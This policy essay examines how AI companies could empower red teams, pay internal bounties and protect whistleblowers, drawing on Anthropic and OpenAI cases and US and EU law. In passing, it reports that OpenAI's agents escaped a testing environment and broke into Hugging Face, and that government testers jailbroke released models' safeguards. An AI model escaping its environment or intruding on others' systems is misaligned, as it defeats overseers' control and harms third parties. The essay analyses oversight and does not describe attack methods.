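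The top security reward is nearly seven times the April prize for defeating the biological safeguards. Part of the difference makes sense, because a software flaw could expose millions of customers' data or help a thief steal a model. But a dependable way to get help with a biological weapon is at least as dangerous, and OpenAI should pay accordingly.

Bounties also do little to help stop a project, because most bounty hunters get involved late and report flaws without learning what the company decides to do about them.

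### Who can stop a project

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's experts assess the risks and draft its Risk Report. Other employees then comment on the draft, looking especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This is the closest the policy comes to having a red team argue against a project.

The comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally make the decision. The comments and report then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a red-teamer's written objection should reach people above the chief executive, but usually after the decision.

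Another gap is that Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant decisions on particular models, but the policy does not require the officer to consult the red team first, or say who the red team reports to. The reporting line matters because, if the team's manager is also responsible for launching the model, the team belongs to the first of Schuett's three lines of defence and must report bad news through someone with a reason to play it down. A team that reports to a chief risk officer, with direct access to the board, would be in a stronger position.

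Anthropic's testers used to have something closer to a veto. The 2023 policy allowed the release of a dangerous model only if expert testers failed to break its safeguards, and version 2.0 still required models that needed ASL-3 safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming before general release. Anthropic judged the results itself, but the testers only had to break the safeguards to block release, not show that its harms outweighed its benefits. Version 3.4 keeps red-teaming as one of several ways to assess the threat from jailbreaks but does not require a model to pass.

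Critics say OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to release a very dangerous model on his own authority. If they are right, the company's red team has no veto either. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though AISI had broken its safeguards and could not confirm that the final repair worked.

A red team's power also depends on how much time it has. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds of paid or volunteer testers usually worked to a fixed time limit, while expert teams had more freedom. But the company sets the launch date for both. In the month before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. This was a serious effort, but a month leaves little time to deal with unwelcome discoveries. After the Amazon report, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to examine one flaw, build and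 test a filter, and agree to restore the model. A red team that found a similar flaw a week before launch would be asking for a delay that executives, engineers and customers had not planned for.

A red team that could veto a release until it found no flaws might block every release. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

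A narrower veto could work. For example, a company could promise not to release a model while any jailbreak rated High or Critical on Anthropic's draft scale remained unfixed. The scale would help here because reviewers may raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. The red team would need the right to set the rating itself, since executives could otherwise avoid the veto by rating jailbreaks too low. So far Anthropic has proposed using the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, not whether to launch a model.

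The researchers whose work took Fable 5 off the market worked for another company and had no authority over the model. Their report had an effect because it reached a government that could issue an order. The result was a crude veto that cut off every user for more than two weeks over a flaw that many older models shared.

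## Would paying employees to report bring out dangerous projects?

Amazon's researchers reported the flaw they found in Fable 5 after the model went on sale. A company's own staff can notice a problem months earlier, while a model is still in training, and an internal bounty would pay them for reporting it.

No frontier AI company appears to pay its employees for reporting dangerous projects. The bounties these companies advertise go to outsiders, and under most proposals for paying AI insiders, the money would come from a government or a charitable funder. Experience with other kinds of reward is the best guide to how a company-run scheme might work.

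### How an internal bounty could work

Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. A new model passes a test meant to warn of this ability. A manager has the test repeated, each time with less effort to draw out the model's abilities, until the model fails. The manager then sends the board only the last result. An engineer who saw all the results reports this and attaches the test logs.

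This report should clearly qualify, because the engineer can show a breach of the company's own rules. The scheme should also cover serious dangers that the framework doesn't mention, although these are harder to judge. Routine discoveries should not count, or red-teamers would have a reason to save their best findings for the bounty. But they should be able to claim the bounty if a manager suppresses their findings.

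The engineer's managers stand to gain from the launch, so someone else has to decide whether the report is right. A small panel could do this if its members own no shares in the company and can demand its records.

The panel could pay a modest sum once it confirms that the evidence is genuine, and a larger one once it works out how serious the danger was. Payment should not depend on the company cancelling the project, because executives could then avoid paying by continuing it.

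Paying employees for reports makes it harder to keep them anonymous, because a bonus on a payslip would identify the engineer who reported. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that a government scheme accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. A lawyer could also collect an internal bounty without the company learning the client's name. This works less well in a small team, because if only five people saw all the test results, the company would have only five suspects. The panel could make the engineer harder to identify by requesting the records of several projects at once.

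### Proposals to pay AI employees

Beri and Baker want a government office to pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their reports. They suggest more than the 10–30% that American financial regulators pay, unless the penalties are very large. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, also calls for federal rewards, because employees who could lose their company stock are afraid to tell the government about dangerous work.

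The campaign website *Extinction Bounties* goes further by proposing that the first person to expose a violation receive the entire bounty, paid from the fines. Nobody at an AI company could then trust colleagues to keep a violation secret. That might deter some secret projects, but it could also stop colleagues from discussing a vague worry before anyone is ready to report it.

Some proposals to increase reporting do not include rewards. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes recommendations to lawmakers in seven areas, including protection for employees' shares and visas, but does not propose paying employees to report.

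Donors are another possible source of money. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that funders compensate AI whistleblowers for part of their losses and create a prize for integrity. Its author guesses that some foundations would pay $1 million to $10 million to place a person with integrity inside OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, lists existing funds that cover costs such as legal proceedings, living expenses and security but do not reward people for speaking up.

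### What a report could cost an employee

Staff at frontier AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

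Suppose an employee with $2 million of shares has a 30% chance of losing them all by reporting a danger and a 10% chance of earning an award. The expected loss is 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. A 10% chance of an award is worth a tenth of the award, so the award must exceed $6 million for the employee to expect a net gain.

That is about 35 times OpenAI's top payment to outsiders for a security flaw, which Pogorelec gives as $172,000. A 10% chance of receiving $172,000 would not, on average, make up for even a 1% chance of losing the shares.

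Protection from retaliation lowers the award needed, and so does a better chance of being paid.

| Situation | Chance of losing the shares | Chance of an award | Award needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 30% | 10% | $6 million |
| Retaliation is common | 60% | 10% | $12 million |
| The law deters most retaliation | 10% | 10% | $2 million |
| Good reports are more likely to earn an award | 30% | 30% | $2 million |
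| Both improvements | 10% | 30% | About $670,000 |

Courts can also help after a company has retaliated. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If retaliation cost the employee a year's pay as well as the $2 million in shares, the loss would be $2.557 million and the award needed would rise to about $7.7 million.

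Now suppose the employee has a 50% chance of winning in court, and that a winner gets the shares back and receives double the lost pay, as Ganz and Koch recommend. A winner ends up $557,000 ahead and a loser $2.557 million behind, so retaliation costs the employee $1 million on average. The award needed falls to $3 million, before legal fees.

A donor or the company could instead promise to replace any shares the employee loses. In the original example, this would cost $600,000 per report on average, the same as a 10% chance of $6 million. A cautious employee would prefer this promise because it removes the risk, and it would attract fewer people hoping to get rich.

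The calculation also leaves out conscience. An employee who would give up $400,000 to do the right thing needs an award of only $2 million, and one who would give up more than $600,000 needs no award at all. Whether rewards are worth having depends on how many employees would give up less than that, and on whether offering money weakens their sense of duty.

### Does money bring out more reports?

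Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers picked at random from two lists of notable cases. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons, while eight acted partly for money. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

This is weak evidence that rewards matter little, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also includes only people who spoke up, mostly with success, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent because nobody offered to cover their losses. The study is better evidence about what holds people back. At least 12 of the 30 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a reward would do little to change that unless employees trust the people who handle the reports.

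The best evidence that paying employees leads them to report wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health companies often bill the government, and a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large, and unlike Beri and Baker's sample, the study includes frauds that came to light by other means.

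The experimental evidence is more mixed. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing but found conflicting evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel ran experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) and found that offering money can reduce reporting. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes research in which material rewards mattered more when people had little inner motivation, for instance because the misconduct seemed minor.

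If this holds at AI companies, a bounty would help most with mundane breaches, such as a skipped test or a missing record. An employee who believes a model could kill thousands of people already has a strong reason to speak, and mainly needs protection. Mundane breaches still matter, because a company that skips a test may not find out how dangerous its model is.

### The American securities programme

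The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known award programme. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. LawAI, a research group, reports that the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each. The largest award on the SEC's list is $279 million, from May 2023.

Payments vary widely from year to year. According to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, 47 people received over $255 million in fiscal year 2024, including about $98 million that two of them shared. The SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report* puts the following year's total at just over $60 million for 48 people, or about $1.25 million each. Both years' averages are below the $6 million in the example.

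The chance of an award is also much lower than 10% for a typical informant. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* attributes about 14,000 of them to two people. Even without those, the SEC paid roughly one person for every 230 tips. At those odds, an employee with the same $600,000 expected loss would need an award of about $140 million.

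This comparison is rough because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years, and an engineer with test logs has a far better chance of an award than the average informant. But a claim can fail even at a late stage. *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* (Jonsson and Wick, 2025) counted 122 award denials in fiscal year 2025.

The programme has uncovered wrongdoing, and Beri and Baker credit it with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. This figure does not show how many people would have reported without an award.

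In 2014 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, reviewed American reward schemes and advised Parliament against copying them. They found no empirical evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports, and noted that the schemes paid few informants and were costly to run. They also feared that rewards would undermine companies' own reporting channels.

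Dyck and his colleagues had already published some evidence that money mattered, although it came from private lawsuits rather than regulators' awards. In 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, found that awards increase the number of reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The objection about cost still stands, because someone has to read the extra reports.

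The effect on internal channels is harder to predict. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns that the US Justice Department's programme rewards only information the department does not already have, so employees have a reason to report there before telling their company. Yet *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to address the problem internally. An internal bounty would give people another reason to try the company first, provided they could still claim a government award later.

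### When no law has been broken

A reward set as a share of a penalty pays nothing if there is no penalty. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a company that releases a model despite tests showing that, with a little jailbreaking, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, the government collects no fine, and an employee promised 30% of any fine receives nothing. An employee who reports the most dangerous project in the industry could therefore earn less than someone who reports a false invoice.

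AI employees can already report some kinds of misconduct through the financial regulators' programmes, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A report that a company lied to investors about its safety tests might qualify for an award. But the award would depend on the lie, so a company that released the same model without lying to investors would owe nothing.

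The new state laws on safety frameworks help only a little. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so an informant paid 30% of it would receive $300,000, a twentieth of what the employee in the example needs. The same share of New York's $3 million maximum would be $900,000.

Congress is considering larger penalties. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, one House bill on frontier AI would allow civil penalties of up to $10 million for breaking emergency orders. An award of 30% of the maximum would be $3 million, half of the $6 million break-even figure. A $6 million award would require a penalty of $20 million with a 30% share, or $60 million with a 10% share.

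Fines based on revenue could reach that level. Ganz and Koch propose them for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, and the same method could work for safety violations. A fine of 1% on a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $50 million, and 30% of that is $15 million.

However, a company can only break a duty that already exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December that would set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If one of them passed, a company that released a blocked model would be breaking the law, and a share of the fine could reward whoever exposed it.

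Lawmakers have found it easier to offer rewards where the offence is clear. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, Senator Mark Warner's office announced. The bill, which then went to the House, would create an award programme at the agency that controls American exports. People who report illegal exports of AI chips could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). Smuggling suits an award because exporting a banned chip is already illegal.

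An internal bounty avoids this problem because a company can choose to pay for evidence of any danger, including one that no legislator has thought of.

### False, late and manufactured reports

Rewards attract false reports, but Beri and Baker argue that their number matters less than how many succeed, since a false report that leads nowhere does not punish an honest company. They also note that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. At 2024's volume, that is about 500 to 800 tips per person, so good ones could easily get lost.

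An AI company's bounty should be easier to manage, because only its own staff could claim it. A false accusation could still delay a launch for weeks or ruin a manager's reputation before the panel dismissed it. The panel could limit the harm by checking the records before telling anyone else, and by refusing further claims from anyone it catches inventing evidence.

Employees might also delay reporting if the award grows with the danger, since someone who notices a small problem in March may earn more by reporting it in June, when it has grown. Paying only the first person to report makes waiting risky. Suppose four colleagues also know, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting by June. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the power of four, or about 41%, so waiting raises the employee's expected award only if the award will grow to more than about 2.4 times its March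 size.

This doesn't help when only one person knows. In that case, the panel could base the award on the harm the project might have caused if nobody had spoken up, so that an early report earned at least as much as a late one. Speed matters more in AI than in most industries. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but AI companies release major models every few months.

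Worse, employees could create the problems they report. One engineer could weaken a safeguard, and a friend could report it and share the award. Government schemes are partly protected against this because the award is always smaller than the penalty, so a company and its informant would gain nothing by staging a violation together. An internal bounty involves no fine, so two employees could profit at the company's expense.

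Refusing to pay anyone who helped cause the problem, as the Justice Department does with people involved in the crime, could discourage reports from those who know the most. Of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, 20–33% were complicit in what they exposed, and such people often know more than anyone else. A company could instead pay them less and refuse payment only to those who planned the violation. It could also pay more for evidence that managers hid a danger than for evidence of a technical flaw, because one dishonest engineer can plant a flaw, but faking a cover-up means forging records that other people also hold.

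### When the employer is both payer and judge

A company that pays for reports about itself has a reason to reject them, because doing so saves money and, more importantly, avoids admitting that something is wrong. Having an outside panel judge the reports helps, but its members may want to be reappointed, and the company could still close the scheme after a year of large payouts.

The company could fix some of these problems in advance by handing the prize money to an independent trustee and writing the terms into employment contracts. At Anthropic, the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint the panel.

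The company might also use the bounty to buy silence. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* says that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up the compensation Congress had created for whistleblowers. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problems in its non-disclosure agreements. The terms of an internal bounty would need to state explicitly that anyone who accepts it can still go to the government.

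Even if an honest panel paid the engineer $6 million, the company could still release the model. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford to settle complaints this way. The rules would therefore need to make the panel send every report it upheld to the board, and to any regulator with the power to stop the project.

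## Is it safe for employees to report?

Few engineers will report a danger for money if they expect the report to end their careers. How safe they are depends largely on whom they tell. Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the law protects employees well if they tell a manager or a government agency that their company has broken the law. Employees have less protection when the danger they report breaks no law, and almost none when they report it to an outside safety group.

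### The companies' own channels

Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choice matters because the obvious recipient, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also helps decide whether models are safe enough to release. Anthropic updates its board on the reports every quarter.

Anthropic promised not to use contracts to silence safety concerns. The 2025 version of its RSP backed this up by leaving employees free to reveal any non-disparagement term in their agreements, meaning a term that forbids criticism of the company. This is useful because if the agreement is secret, nobody outside knows that a former employee has promised to keep quiet.

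On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that it had given to staff the month before. The revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Employees with a concern are often unsure at first, and they may be willing to ask a question long before they would make a formal accusation.

The policy's main weakness is that it deals with breaches of the RSP, so when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also reduced what staff could report as a breach. An employee who thinks a new model needs stronger safeguards may now be objecting to something the RSP allows.

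OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, describes the policy as quite general, with few specific protections. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, so an employee may be confiding in the same people who would have to respond in the company's defense.

OpenAI had also not promised to publish figures on how many reports it receives and what it does about them. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants every company to publish these figures. Doing so would cost little and reveal no technical secrets. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports in a year, its board should suspect that employees did not know about the channel or did not trust it.

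Less is known about the other companies. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, and neither replied. xAI had not published one by then either. When a former director of public policy at Meta spoke out in a book about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private process instead of a court, to stop her promoting it. Another AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing systems.

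Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers, even those that publish nothing, to give their safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Anthropic's quarterly updates are therefore close to the legal minimum.

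### OpenAI's disputes in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner gave a different explanation, which Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's models and research from foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it.

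Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the memo. The leak OpenAI cited was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for going to its own board, one of the safest channels any company has. The leak may still have broken the rules, so OpenAI may have had both a good reason and a bad one for firing him.

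A dispute followed in May over the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI had threatened to withhold shares that departing employees had already earned, and according to LawAI, the agreement prohibited even criticism based only on public facts. Under pressure from the press, OpenAI apologised and promised to leave the provisions out of future contracts.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

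The letter asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, which makes the letter more reasonable than a demand to publish anything. But it leaves open who decides which disclosures are necessary.

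In July insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy three months later. So press attention had improved both its contracts and its openness within a year. But as LawAI notes, companies can still ask employees to sign away many of their rights. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee has to take the risk of reporting before knowing whether it will.

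### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Sayidali and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove retaliation in a case like this. The timing is suspicious, but people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct, and recently raising a concern shouldn't make someone immune from discipline. To judge the case fairly, one would need to know the complaint against her, the evidence for it, and how the company treated similar cases. OpenAI has most of that information, while her colleagues see only that an executive objected to a launch and soon lost her job.

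### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

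The researchers denied wrongdoing in a letter on 8 October, and each described a different situation:

- **Korbak** had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the external evaluator that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
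- **Balesni** had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning clear enough for people to monitor. The letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported this within minutes, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch.

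The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI answered the next day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Turner, Scorah and Koch noted on 12 October that OpenAI had offered no further evidence.

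The public facts could support either side. Details of a company's infrastructure can help an intruder, so OpenAI has good reason to control them. But METR was investigating how AI agents had got out of a testing environment, and it is hard to explain such an escape without describing the systems involved. Wang's account does not involve an outside group, which suggests that OpenAI may have had a separate complaint against each researcher.

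The dismissals could make other employees more guarded with outside investigators, even if every dismissal was justified. OpenAI had let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days after the break-in, and critics said it had given METR too little time and access. An employee who helps with the next investigation may now answer each question as narrowly as possible or pass it to a lawyer, which would make outside evaluation slower and less informative.

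Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the dismissals looked like the firing of whistleblowers and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wanted to know what the researchers had shared, and with whom, before judging OpenAI. But he knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thought there probably should not be one. A rule that protected sharing with any group that called itself a safety organisation would be easy to abuse. That objection is weaker in Korbak's case because OpenAI had invited METR in.

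### Resigning in public

Two days after the dismissals, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He thought the company rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and he wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants.

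OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. TechCrunch covered both his resignation and the three dismissals, and reported no connection between them.

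Robinson's complaint would be difficult to put through a reporting channel. These channels work best when somebody breaks a rule, skips a test or hides a result. He described a company that could follow its own procedures at every launch and still, in his view, take too much risk, so an investigator would find no single person at fault.

Anthropic has had public resignations too. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, left in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. That is a good sign for open discussion at the company, but agreeing with a general warning is much less risky than revealing a bad test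 result.

Some resignations of this kind are about something other than a dangerous project. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Another, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

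A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it is a poor substitute for a report. People who leave usually still have a duty of confidentiality to their old employer, so they can talk about their concerns more freely than they can share their evidence. They also lose access to the project, and the company loses someone who was willing to object.

### What California law covers

California has two main protections. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, forbids companies in every industry to retaliate against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, inside the company or to a government agency.

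SB 53 goes further, but only for employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. Such a risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also come from one of a few causes, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack with little human oversight, or escaping control.

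These employees can go to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate or act. The company cannot use a contract to stop them. The table shows roughly when the two laws forbid retaliation.

| What the employee reports | To a suitable manager or the authorities | To an outside safety group or the press |
|---|---|---|
| The company has broken a law | Yes, for any employee | Generally no |
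| The company has broken no law, but there is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Yes, if the employee's job is to deal with such risks | Generally no |
| The company has broken no law, and the danger is smaller or of another kind | Generally no | Generally no |

The laws can work together, so an employee's legal protection can depend on the company's own safety rules. The engineer in the earlier example sees a manager repeat a dangerous-capability test until the model fails it. If the company's safety framework forbids this, the manager may have caused a violation of SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks. The engineer could then use the older law, even without a job in safety. But if the company has rewritten its framework to allow such tests, there is no longer a violation, and the engineer may lose that protection.

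The last row shows the biggest gap. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little jailbreaking, can teach terrorists to make conventional explosives and use them in attacks. LawAI was discussing an earlier draft of SB 53, but the final law's list of weapons also leaves out conventional explosives. A safety tester who warned the government about the model might have no protection unless the company had broken another law.

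Sayidali and colleagues give another example: an OpenAI employee foresees the break-in at Hugging Face and warns a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The damage was far below SB 53's threshold, and it would be hard to say in advance which law a group of AI agents would cause the company to break. Yet a regulator would most want to receive this kind of early, uncertain warning.

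Other states have simpler rules. Illinois protects employees in any industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public. New York also protects some reports of danger where no law is broken. An AI researcher in a New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

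### Europe and the bill in Congress

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people, including employees and contractors, who report breaches of EU law. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and in November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting them.

European law also closes part of the American gap. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. An employee who reports that a company has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach of the law, while an American colleague would be reporting only a danger. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

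US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The people they could report to would include managers with the power to act, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress.

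In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Neither the separate bill nor the amendment had become law by early December.

The proposal would make a case like that of the executive dismissed in January easier to judge, if her warnings counted as a report of a substantial and specific danger. She would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, not that it was the only reason. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The company could rebut this presumption, but it would have to produce evidence. This change is sensible because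 the company usually holds the records that show why it acted.

Under the bill, an employee who won could get the job back, along with double the lost pay, interest and compensation. But the bill is unclear on whether lost pay includes shares. For an engineer on median pay at Anthropic, double back pay for a year would be about $1.1 million if a court counted the shares and about half that if it did not. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to make this clear, because the law is uncertain on shares that an employee has not yet fully earned.

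They also object to the bill's wording on a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. A whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had added a weak filter could then argue that it had responded and that the employee had no protection. The federal law for government employees uses the same standard of danger without this extra test, so judges would not have to invent a new standard if the words were removed.

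The bill would also leave out many people at organisations such as METR, who may see unreleased models but do not work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone with access under a written agreement. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies, supports their proposal. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

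Even with this extension, the bill would probably not have covered what Korbak and Balesni describe. They say they were talking to outside organisations as part of their work, and neither METR nor another AI company is a regulator. Routine cooperation with an evaluator needs a different kind of protection, most likely in the agreement between the company and the evaluator.

### How a channel could protect secrets

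Companies have good reasons to restrict what employees disclose and to whom. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's engineers. A well-meaning employee could also help criminals or a foreign government by publishing details of a model's dangerous ability.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already offers a partial solution. It lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Investigators can then see the secret without it being exposed to competitors. But like the older California law, the act doesn't protect someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation. Congress could extend it to cover substantial and specific dangers.

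A report also does not have to include the company's most valuable secrets. The engineer who saw the repeated tests could give the authorities the dates, scores and instructions without revealing how the company trained the model. If investigators needed more, they could demand it from the company and keep it on a secure system. A small government office with technically trained staff could do this, and companies would have less to fear from it than from a leak to the press.

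LawAI suggests that companies would worry less about secrets if the official channel were the only one the law protected. That would be too restrictive, because the office might be slow or might ignore a report for political reasons. The European approach is better, since it allows people to go public after the official routes have failed. But the usual European deadline for a response is three months, nearly as long as the gap between major AI models. A report made in the last weeks of training could still be unanswered when the model went on sale. For catastrophic risks, a few days would be a more suitable limit for a first response.

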